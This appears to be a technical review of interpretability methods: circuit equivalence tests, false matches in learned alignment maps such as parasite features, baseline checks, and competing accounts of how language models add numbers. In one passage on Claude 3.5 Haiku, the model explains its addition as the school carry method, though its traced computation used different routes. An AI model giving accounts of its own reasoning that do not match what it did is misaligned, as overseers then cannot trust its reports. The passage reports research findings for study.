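For Queloz and Beckmann, trust in a model depends on whether sound mechanisms are reliably active and control its output, even if other mechanisms are active too. In Anthropic's example of one such sound mechanism, Claude 3.5 Haiku read about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and suggested asking about visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, linked the symptoms to this suggestion. When the researchers inhibited these features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. But a researcher who accepts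 that a model has several mechanisms still has to show that each exists and how much each contributes.

### When two explanations are equivalent

Two circuits with different connections may have the same explanation. Chen and colleagues compare the connections in their circuits, but not the variables the circuits carry, so both circuits could follow the high-level model "find the repeated name and choose the other one". To find out, a researcher would have to locate that model's variables in each circuit and test them with interchange interventions.

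Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this definition, the two XOR algorithms are not equivalent, although they always give the same answer. A network whose only hidden neurons carry "A and not B" and "B and not A" implements the second algorithm but not the first. Both neurons are 0 for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), so they can't carry "A or B", which the first algorithm requires. But merely storing a variable as its opposite would not make an algorithm different.

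Nobody can check every possible network, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from a sample. Their test compares two networks without requiring anyone to write down an interpretation of either:

1. Make a variant of each network by changing parts outside its circuit for the task. The variant should have the same interpretation as the original.
2. Check whether each network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, allowing for linear transformations.
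3. Repeat this n times, and let s be the number of comparisons in which the network's own variant was at least as close. The score is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

Each round has two comparisons. The score is 0 if a network's own variant is always closer, so that s is 2n, and 1 if it is closer only half the time, in which case the test can't distinguish the networks.

They tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Networks with the same algorithm scored high with each other. Networks with different sorting-based algorithms scored 0.43 on average with each other, but 0.01 with networks that used counting-based algorithms. On the IOI task, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

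The test is less helpful when two searches find different circuits in the same network, because it requires knowing which parts lie outside the circuit, and the searches disagree about that. A more direct approach is to test both circuits on the same new inputs with the same interventions. If both match the network every time, the remaining difference between them may not matter for the purpose at hand. Otherwise, at least one of them is wrong or incomplete.

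### Reporting several explanations

A researcher who has run only one search can't know how much of the circuit is accidental, so it is better to run several and describe all the circuits they find. For the IOI experiment, a fair summary would be: "Twenty searches found circuits of about 930 connections that chose the right name 99.6% of the time with everything else set to zero. Eleven connections appeared in every circuit and were over 90% accurate on their own." This shows that the circuits vary but share a common core, without claiming that the intact network runs twenty mechanisms.

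Researchers should also report how much overlap to expect by chance, how much the circuits differ when only the random seed changes, and whether the search method favoured circuits with little overlap. They should measure each circuit's accuracy with only the selected connections kept. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of each selected part could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, which hides the differences between circuits.

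For groups of neurons, Yavuz recommends reporting the model's lead before the intervention and the sizes of the subsets that are enough to change the answer. He also recommends a control that takes the neurons' activations from other questions of the same kind, because the capital-city neurons passed the comparison with random neurons but failed this control. If the remaining explanations predict different results for some intervention, the researcher should run it before publishing them as alternatives.

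## Ruling out matches that the search itself created

An alignment map can pass an interchange test even if the network never computes the variable being tested. DAS and similar methods adjust the map until swaps give the outputs that the high-level model predicts. A very flexible map can produce those outputs by itself. Even a simple map can produce them by connecting two directions in the network that are unrelated in normal use.

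### A map that does the calculation itself

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a few assumptions, a researcher who may use any reversible map can match any algorithm for a task with any network that solves the task. The match holds for every interchange intervention, so IIA is 100%.

The adding network shows how this is possible. Suppose the inputs are digits, L1 holds z, L2 holds x, and L3 holds x + y. The output is L1 + L3, so nothing uses L2. A researcher wrongly believes that the network first computes y + z. With the base [1, 3, 5] and the source [4, 5, 6], this hypothesis predicts 1 + 11 = 12. The following map gives that result:

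1. Work out the input from the activations. Every input gives different activations, so only [1, 3, 5] gives L1 = 5, L2 = 1 and L3 = 4.
2. Translate the activations into new coordinates. One of them holds y + z, which is 8 here, and the others identify the input.
3. Replace the 8 with the source's value, 11. The coordinates now combine a y + z of 11 with the input [1, 3, 5], which never happens on a real input.
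4. Translate back. Since no input has this combination, the map can assign it any activations that no input produces. L1 = 0, L2 = 0.5 and L3 = 12 will do, because they make the network return 12.

The swap succeeds although the network never adds y and z. In effect, the map contains a table with the right answer for every swap. The map always has unused activations available, because L2 can take any fractional value.

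The proof builds a map of this kind layer by layer. It assumes that:

- one could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as one can with texts;
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer;
- every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer;
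- the network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers with random weights almost surely meet the second assumption, if we ignore rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory, but it seems to hold in practice even for language models with large vocabularies. The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, and it could still be impossible to learn that map from a limited number of examples.

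### Perfect scores in untrained networks

To find out whether such maps can be learned, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as maps and made them more flexible by adding layers or neurons. In their first task, the one about two pairs of objects, IIA for the two comparisons fell sharply in the network's third layer when the map was a rotation, as in the original DAS experiment. With a non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so the scores no longer showed where the network combines the comparisons into an answer. The most flexible map also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

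The second experiment used the IOI task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The high-level model's only variable was whether the names come in the order ABAB (as in "A and B … A gave it to") or ABBA. Only the two largest models learned the task, but the non-linear map reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The map itself must have learned the task, so the perfect score was not evidence about how the network worked.

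One clear sign of trouble was low IIA on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training. The map had learned something about particular names that did not carry over to others.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss any variable that the network stores in a non-linear way. If they allow every map, they can confirm any hypothesis. They have no agreed way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it.

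### Which maps to allow

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of this problem long before modern neural networks. They argued that if any mapping between physical states and computational states is allowed, the claim that a physical system implements a computation becomes trivial. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, respond by defining implementation relative to a class of permitted maps. For example, a network may implement an algorithm relative to rotations, or only relative to some larger class.

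Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small circuit for the task about two pairs. The circuit computes the final answer in one step from all four objects. It also records whether the first pair matches, but never uses this. Someone who knows the answer and whether the first pair matches can work out whether the second pair does. A reversible recoding can therefore turn these two values into the two comparisons, and the circuit then counts as implementing the algorithm that compares each pair and combines the results. But changing the first comparison under this recoding also overwrites the final answer, because the circuit never derives the answer from the comparisons. They ask whether we would want to say that this circuit implements the algorithm. A researcher who permitted only rotations would conclude that it does not.

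They also consider what it takes for part of a system to represent something. On the account they adopt, it has to meet three conditions:

- It carries information about the property.
- The system uses that information to perform the task.
- It could misrepresent the property.

In the adding example, the activations carry information about y + z, but the network does not use it. The second condition can rule out this false match only if there is already some other reason to limit the maps. Geiger and colleagues suggest that a part meets the condition if it plays the right causal role once the map has translated the activations, and an unrestricted map can give y + z that role. They argue that the choice of maps should depend on what we want from computational explanations, particularly generalisation and prediction. By that standard, the IOI map that failed on new names was a bad one.

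The third condition gives some support for preferring simpler high-level models. Suppose a network compares objects correctly except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. A high-level model with a special exception for that pair would match the network perfectly. A simpler model without the exception would be slightly less accurate, but a researcher could use it to explain the wrong answer as the network misrepresenting the pair. Similar reasoning might favour a rotation with an IIA of 95% over a very flexible map with 100%, but it does not determine how much accuracy to give up for simplicity.

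### Whether networks store variables linearly

Limiting the search to linear maps does little harm if networks store their variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues list linear accounts of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, game playing and syntax, among others. These successes show that linear maps often work, but they are weaker evidence that non-linear variables are rare, because the studies used methods that assume linearity and would not have found them.

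The clearest counterexample comes from small recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time. Csordás and colleagues trained some to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a vector whose direction identified the symbol and whose size gave its position. If a symbol occurred twice, both vectors lay along the same line, so no rotation could separate them.

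Evidence from transformers is less clear. One group reported that a model trained on the board game Othello represented the board non-linearly, but later work has questioned that reading. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Sutter and colleagues count this as evidence against linear storage, whereas Geiger and colleagues describe such features as linear but with more than one dimension. The disagreement is partly about what "linear" means, since a circle lies in a plane and a rotation can isolate that plane. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. Linear maps are therefore a sensible place to start, though they can also produce false matches.

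### Joining an inactive direction to an informative one

In 2024, Makelov, Lange and colleagues described one kind of false match, which they call an interpretability illusion. It combines a direction that separates the inputs but has no effect on the output with one that affects the output but is dormant on ordinary inputs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied the same year. (Geiger is an author of both papers.) *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the exchange.

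Here is a small example. A network choosing between "is" and "are" has three neurons:

| Neuron | "The manager" | "The managers" | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −1 | +1 | None |
| b | −1 | +1 | Normally determines the verb |
| c | 0 | 0 | Would affect the verb if it were active |

The network chooses "are" if b + 3c is above 0. Patching a from "The managers" into "The manager" doesn't change the output, because nothing depends on a. Patching c doesn't change it either, because c is 0 on both inputs. But if the researcher instead patches along the diagonal between a and c, the output changes. The inputs differ by 2 in a and by 0 in c, and the patch adds half of that difference to each, so a rises from −1 to 0 and c from 0 to 1. Now b + 3c is −1 + 3 = 2, and the network chooses "are". The researcher may conclude that the diagonal carries the subject's number, although the intact network uses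 only b. A plain rotation is enough to find this diagonal.

According to Sutter and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues consider such a match unfaithful because it uses a direction that has no effect on the output. The reply is that a genuine variable can also have a component in such a direction. Suppose an early part of the network writes the subject's number to both a and c, setting both to −1 for singular and +1 for plural, and later parts read only c. The network then stores the number exactly along the diagonal, but the half stored in a has no effect on the output.

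The reply is convincing on one point, that a component without effect is not enough to show that a match is false. But the two cases still differ in whether c varies on ordinary inputs, which a researcher can check by recording c. In the false match, patching gives c a value that it never has on ordinary inputs.

### How a subject's gender can seem to control the verb

That check fails if the direction that affects the output is already active on ordinary inputs. Sutter and colleagues study this case, and call a false match a parasite feature when it joins a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that affects the output.

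Their example is the deliberately absurd rule that masculine subjects in English take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". The example adds a neuron, g, to a normal language model. This neuron is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. No other part of the model uses g, so the model behaves as before. Another direction, n, encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, and the model outputs "are" if n is above 0. "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" are both singular, so n is −1 for both.

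Now describe the activations with two new coordinates:

u = g

v = n − g

To translate back, g = u and n = u + v. For the man, u is −1 and v is 0. For the woman, u is +1 and v is −2. If the researcher replaces the man's u with the woman's and leaves v alone, n becomes 1 + 0 = 1:

| Run | g | n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man…" | −1 | −1 | is |
| "The woman…" | +1 | −1 | is |
| "The man…", with g from "The woman…" | +1 | −1 | is |
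| "The man…", with n from "The woman…" | −1 | −1 | is |
| "The man…", with u from "The woman…" | +1 | +1 | are |

Gender now seems to control the verb, but only because v ties n to g, and that tie exists in the map and not in the model. The resulting activations don't look unusual either, because with g and n both at +1 they are the ones the model would have on "The women next to the counter".

In this example, a rotation can't quite do the same, because it can transfer at most half of the change in g to n, which moves n from −1 to 0 but not past it. If the two values of g were −3 and +3 instead, a rotation would be enough.

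Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can always create such a match under three conditions:

- Moving far enough along one direction always gives one output, and moving far enough the opposite way always gives the other.
- Along a second direction, the two groups of inputs lie on opposite sides, with a gap between them.
- The two directions are not parallel, and each group is compact enough for one map to handle every swap. Swaps between groups have to change the output, and swaps within a group must not.

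The last condition limits how strongly the map can respond to a change in g. Suppose g ranges from −1.2 to −0.8 for masculine subjects and from 0.8 to 1.2 for feminine ones. The map adds some multiple of the change in g to n. Swaps between groups change g by at least 1.6 and must move n by more than 1, so the multiple must be above 0.625. Swaps within a group change g by at most 0.4 and must move n by less than 1, so the multiple must be below 2.5. Any value in between works, including the 1 in the example.

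The proof also requires the network's ordinary answers to agree with the high-level model, because swaps within a group leave the output unchanged. The gender rule doesn't meet this requirement, since patching one singular feminine subject into another leaves the verb as "is", while the rule predicts "are". A similar theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions.

Sutter and colleagues got this effect in a real model without adding a neuron. They tested the gender rule on Pythia-1b, which has about a billion parameters. They rotated the activation at the subject's last token and then applied a linear map to two of the rotated coordinates, which adds only four numbers to what DAS learns. Swapping one of those coordinates between subjects of different gender strongly shifted the odds of singular versus plural verbs on new sentences, most of all in layer 4. A rotation alone had a weaker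 and less consistent effect.

They then made the topic of a review appear to control its sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B. The map linked entertainment with "positive" and food with "negative". They patched one coordinate of each sentence's activation from a sentence on the other topic. For example, patching from "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" into "The concert was impressive and rewarding" should favour "negative", although both sentences are positive. On average, these patches made the target label 37 times more probable relative to the other label.

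### The carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B

Nobody would propose the gender rule as an explanation, so a false match for it does no harm. A false match for the carry in addition is more serious because the carry is a plausible variable, and MIB includes it in its hypothesis for two-digit sums. Under that hypothesis, a model adds the ones digits and the tens digits separately, then adds 1 to the tens if the ones total more than 9. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so patching the carry from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 91 to 81.

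The benchmark's tests with rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, although the model gets over 99% of such sums right. With the slightly more flexible map, Sutter and colleagues found a match whose accuracy was high and peaked in layer 20. They gave three reasons to think this match was a parasite feature.

The first test required the swap to change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. The same kind of map achieved at least 96.6% accuracy for every one of these numbers, even though no sensible method of addition would, for example, make the answer 7 larger whenever there is a carry. The success with 10 is therefore much less impressive.

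The second reason came from a plot of how the answer changed as they moved activations to points all over the two-dimensional subspace. The sums with and without a carry formed two separate groups, but moving from one group to the other did not cross the boundary where the answer changed. The plot for the gender rule showed the same pattern. For ordinary subject–verb agreement, which Pythia-1b does perform, each group lay in the region for its own verb.

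Finally, they removed the subspace. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% after removing random subspaces of the same size. If all last digits are equally likely, 45% of sums have a carry. If a model lost its only record of the carry and treated every sum as having none, it would be right about 55% of the time.

The small drop suggests that Llama-3.1-8B doesn't need this subspace for addition. This evidence isn't decisive, because later parts of the model may have compensated for the loss through self-repair, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge. The carry might also have reached the answer by a second route that was active all along. In either case, the subspace could be part of the computation even if the model can add without it.

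Calling this match a parasite is also difficult because the definition requires the two directions to be causally independent, a condition that Sutter and colleagues define only informally. One sign of independence is that the directions concern unrelated properties, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number. That sign can't apply here because a carry changes the tens digit. The evidence therefore comes from the other targets, the plot and the ablation, which together make a fairly strong case. That case concerns only this match, and the model may still represent the carry elsewhere or in a non-linear form.

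### Running the search where there is nothing to find

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, is named after a 2009 experiment. Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis tested many brain regions without correcting for the number of tests, and found some that seemed to respond.

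The paper reports a similar result for BERT with random weights. Some of its activations on 300 film reviews correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations. It would not help when a result is large compared with chance but no larger than an untrained network produces. Researchers can catch such results by running the whole analysis on the untrained network too and comparing the scores.

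Random weights are one possible baseline. A researcher can also randomise a single block of layers, apply a random rotation to the activations, shuffle the labels, or use a network from partway through its training. Each baseline tests a different alternative explanation for a match. For example, the random rotations in the Alpaca study showed that an arbitrary subspace would not produce the match, but they did not show whether the search would also have succeeded on an untrained model.

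*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes such baselines as needing little compute, since many require no retraining of the network and 20 are enough for a significance test at the 5% level. Baselines for alignment maps need more, because the researcher has to repeat the search for each one. At the speed Chang and colleagues reported for Gemma-2-2B, DAS needs about 20 minutes per layer, so 20 baselines for one layer would take six or seven hours. That is practical for an important site, but not for every layer and token.

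### A checklist for learned maps

A researcher who has found a good match should try to make it fail. The checks below catch different mistakes, so passing one doesn't make the others unnecessary.

1. **Run the same search on a network with random weights.** Use the same type of map and the same amount of training. If the score is just as high, it says nothing about what the network learned. A low score does not rule out a parasite feature, which may depend on directions that exist only after training. For that, keep the trained network and give the search a target that must be false, such as a carry that changes the answer by 7.

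2. **Use the simplest map that works.** Start with single neurons, go on to rotations and then to other linear maps, and try non-linear maps last. Report the score for each. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer map matched the IOI algorithm at every stage of training, so its score was uninformative. The rotation's score rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, which makes it the more believable of the two. But the carry experiment shows that four extra numbers can be enough for a false match.

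3. **Remove the subspace and see whether performance falls.** Compare the result with removing random subspaces of the same size. If performance hardly changes, look for compensation before concluding that the network doesn't use the subspace, for example by holding suspected backups at their original activations. If it falls a great deal, the network needs something in the subspace, which may not be the variable in the hypothesis.

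4. **Plot the outputs across the subspace.** This is practical if the subspace has one or two dimensions. Mark where ordinary inputs lie, and check that inputs with different values of the variable fall in regions with different outputs. Also check whether patched activations lie far from all ordinary ones, as they do when the map makes use of a dormant direction.

5. **Test the map on new kinds of input.** New names were enough to expose the map in the IOI experiment. New words did not expose the one for sentiment, which had learned from words such as "movie" and "meal" and still worked on "concert" and "breakfast". It is better to choose inputs that separate the hypothesis from its rivals. Plural subjects would refute the gender rule at once, because "The men" takes "are" without any swap. No two-digit sum can refute the carry hypothesis in this way, since it gives the right answer to all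 of them.

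## A worked case: how language models add numbers

Most people who add 36 and 59 on paper can explain that they added the ones, carried the 1, and added the tens. This makes addition convenient for trying out causal abstraction. The obvious high-level model takes four lines to write, and researchers have proposed several competing models, some for the same networks.

### The school method as a high-level model

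Call the two numbers a and b. The school method computes the answer's last digit (D), the carry (C) and the number of tens (T):

D = last digit of (ones of a + ones of b)

C = 1 if the ones add up to 10 or more, otherwise 0

T = tens of a + tens of b + C

output = 10T + D

On the base input 36 + 59, the ones add up to 15, so D is 5, C is 1, T is 9 and the output is 95. On the source input 21 + 42, D is 3, C is 0 and the output is 63. The model makes a prediction for each of two swaps:

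- **Carry.** Setting C to 0 makes T equal to 3 + 5 + 0 = 8, so the output is 85.
- **Last digit.** Setting D to 3 changes nothing else, so the output is 93.

Both outputs are wrong as arithmetic, which makes them good tests. Any network that adds correctly returns 95 without intervention, but it is unlikely to return 85 unless something inside it acts as a carry. The exception is when the search itself creates the match, as it did for the carry that Sutter and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B.

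### Two routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined what Claude 3.5 Haiku does with the prompt "calc: 36+59=". To see what each interpretable feature responds to, they recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found two routes that run in parallel:

1. One route estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 leads to one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to one for a sum near 92.
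2. The other works out the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 leads to one for adding such a number, then to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and finally to one for a sum ending in 5.

Together, the routes give 95 without needing a carry. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate within 5 of the true sum is enough to pick out the right one. Here the estimate is 92, which is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85.

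The feature for 6 and 9 works like one entry in a memorised addition table, and it is also active in text that isn't about arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, so the feature helps determine the last digit. This result isn't evidence against carrying, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1, and the school method would also give 1998.

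The routes come from an attribution graph, which describes a replacement model with 30 million interpretable features rather than Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Like other attribution graphs, it does not explain the attention patterns or the error terms. The researchers prune the graph and group similar features by hand. The result is a hypothesis, which they test by intervening on the original model.

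Some of these interventions are weaker tests than they appear, because the technique holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, which makes effects before that layer agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. The graph and the swaps are good evidence that both routes exist, but they can't establish that no other route contributes or how often the model adds this way.

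### What the model wrote about its method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the sum in a conversation, then asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. They traced the answer "95" in this conversation and found the same features as before.

The reply describes a correct way to add 36 and 59, but not the two routes the model used. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add because training strengthened whatever internal computation gave the right answer. Its explanation therefore doesn't have to match its computation.

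A written explanation can still suggest useful hypotheses. This one describes the school method, so it predicts that a carry swap will turn 95 into 85. The graph provides evidence against it by showing a route to the answer without a carry. This evidence is weaker than a direct test because the graph leaves out part of the computation, which could include a carry.

### A bag of heuristics

Researchers can examine openly available models more thoroughly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the four basic arithmetic operations in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, and MLPs from about layer 16 onwards write the answer there. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96 when they replaced everything else with average activations. Only about 200 neurons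 (1.5%) in each of the later layers were needed for a high score.

Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One neuron activates on subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. On "226 − 68 =", it adds a little to the logit of 158, as do other neurons whose patterns fit the problem. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics because the answer comes from many small, separate contributions. They matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation with at least one such pattern.

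They then ablated all the neurons for one pattern at a time. On prompts that fit the pattern, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other prompts. They say accuracy didn't fall further because other heuristics also support the right answer and some neurons stay inactive on prompts that fit their pattern.

These ablations show that the neurons affect the prompts they are expected to affect, but not that they carry the proposed variables. A stricter test would be to replace the activations of the neurons that track the answer's range with their activations on a prompt whose answer lies in a different range. If the neurons carry the proposed variables, the output should move into the new range and keep its original last digit.

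### Rotations on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a more orderly account for GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which correctly answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They describe the activation for a number a with nine terms, namely a itself and, for each period T of 2, 5, 10 and 100, the pair

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

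Each pair gives a position on a circle, like the hand of a clock, and the circles and the straight line for a together form a generalised helix. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, the position of the digit 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles add up to 342°, the position of 95. Both results are consistent with the sum 95, again without a carry.

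To test whether GPT-J represents numbers as a helix, researchers ran it on a sum with a different first number and patched in the activation for the right one. Patching the full activation raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34 at the best layer. An activation rebuilt from the nine helix terms raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for nine principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal effect, so the helix isn't flexible enough to fit any arrangement of the numbers.

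In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that adds the angles. Their evidence is therefore stronger for the variables before and after the addition than for the mechanism between them. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

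### Digit by digit

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, came closest to testing the school method with swaps. They looked for separate groups of MLP neurons for the ones, tens and hundreds digits in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B. If the base is 347 + 231 = 578 and the source is 261 + 512 = 773, patching the ones group should change the answer from 578 to 573.

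| Model | Ones | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The table gives the share of addition swaps that produced exactly the predicted number, using the best threshold for choosing neurons. When a swap made another answer more likely, that answer was mostly the predicted one, so the groups do control particular digits. But many swaps failed to change the output as predicted, and the groups were large. On average, about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to one of them.

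None of these sums involved a carry. In a separate test, Baeumel and colleagues patched the ones group from 347 + 415 = 762, where the ones do carry, into 347 + 231 = 578. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so this group determines the last digit but not the carry. The result also counts against the model using a simple estimate of the sum's size, because 582 is closer to 578 than 572 is. An estimate that only placed the sum in the 570s would still fit the result.

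Two other papers looked for the carry. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes four stages of addition in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but relies on probes and similar tools, which can't show that the model uses a carry. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that interventions on a learned carry subspace did not support a simple causal account. The paper notes that the network may still have information about carries.

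### Adding months as numbers

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model represents the months in a circle, so it could plausibly find the answer by moving six steps around the circle. They used DAS to look for where the model represents the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. For example, copying the representation of the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December.

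At the last token, IIA for the starting month was close to 100% just before the MLP in layer 18 and about 80 points lower just after it. IIA for the answer reached 100% after this layer. The pattern was similar for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, which suggested that the model used the same mechanism for all of them.

To check this, they patched between tasks. Patching from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February", the month that 14 corresponds to. Patching from "six months after August" into a sum made it answer 14. If the model had added around a circle of twelve months, the second patch should have given 2. Patches from months into sums gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases.

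Patching also located the source of some mistakes. On month questions the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", 63% of the patches still gave the correct sum (here, 30). In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

Feucht and colleagues call this base-10 addition, though it differs from the method taught in school. It uses circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, much like the helix. They traced it to 28 neurons in layer 18, which fall into groups by period. Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%. Setting every other MLP neuron in that layer to zero instead left accuracy at 86%.

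### Whether the accounts conflict

Some of the accounts describe different networks and inputs. Only Lindsey and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers below 100, while Baeumel and colleagues used three-digit numbers, for which a model may need something extra. But different networks can't fully explain why the accounts differ, because the heuristics and helix accounts both describe GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

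Much of the remaining difference is in the level of detail. The same regularity in a network can appear under several names:

| What the part responds to | Heuristics | Digit groups | Periods | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the sum is even | Parity pattern | Ones | 2 | Last-digit route |
| The last digit of the sum | Remainder pattern | Ones | 2, 5 and 10 | Last-digit route |
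| The rough size of the sum | Range pattern | Tens and hundreds | 50, 100 and the straight line | Size route |

Baeumel and colleagues found some direct support for this reading. In a small sample, a neuron for even results belonged to the ones group and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. One of the 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B resembles Haiku's table entries. On questions about hours, one of its two inputs is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. A collection of such neurons could add the angles.

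The accounts differ on whether the ones digits affect the tens digit through a carry, and on whether the network adds by rotation or by looking up memorised combinations. Swaps could help settle both questions. The table gives predictions for the base 36 + 59 and the source 21 + 42.

| Intervention | School method | Size and last-digit routes | Rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap only the carry | 85 | No such variable | No such variable |
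| Swap the ones digits of both numbers before the addition | 83 | 93 | 93 |
| Move both numbers half a step forward on every circle and the line | No prediction | No prediction | 96 |

The second intervention is the most useful. In the school method, changing the ones from 6 and 9 to 1 and 2 also removes the carry, so the answer becomes 80 + 3 = 83. In the two-route account, the size estimate stays near 92, so the model should output 93, the nearest number ending in 3. For the rotation account, the researcher would swap the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 and leave the others unchanged.

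The third intervention sets the activations to represent the inputs as 36.5 and 59.5. A memorised table has no entry for such numbers, so if the model still answered 96, and was also right on many other such pairs, that would favour rotation. A wrong answer would be less informative, because no real input produces these activations.

### A report on one explanation

Of these accounts, the one for Llama-3.1-8B comes closest to a complete causal abstraction, because it has named variables, sites and swap results. A short report on it could look like this:

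| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Claim | At the last token, the MLP in layer 18 does much of the work of adding two numbers. The model uses the same mechanism for sums, months, weekdays and hours. |
| Inputs covered | Sums of two numbers from 1 to 100, and questions that count forward by up to two full cycles of months, weekdays or hours. |
| Score | Before the layer 18 MLP, IIA is above 95% for both inputs in the questions about months, weekdays and hours. For ordinary sums it is only about 60% at this layer. After the layer, IIA for the answer reaches 100%. |
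| Pathways tested | Removing 28 neurons lowers accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, and keeping only those in the layer's MLP gives 86%. Some of the computation therefore takes place elsewhere. |
| Checks for false matches | Patches between separately trained tasks give the predicted sums. Probes trained on sums can also steer the other tasks, but only with a scaling factor of 10. |
| Unexplained | How the model converts a sum into a month, why some answers are 100 too high, and which neurons handle the larger periods. The 28 neurons do worst when both numbers are large. |

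A similar report on Claude 3.5 Haiku would have to leave the score blank. Its claim would cover the sum 36 + 59 and a few related texts. Its first open question would be what happens when the ones digits change from a pair that produces a carry to a pair that doesn't.
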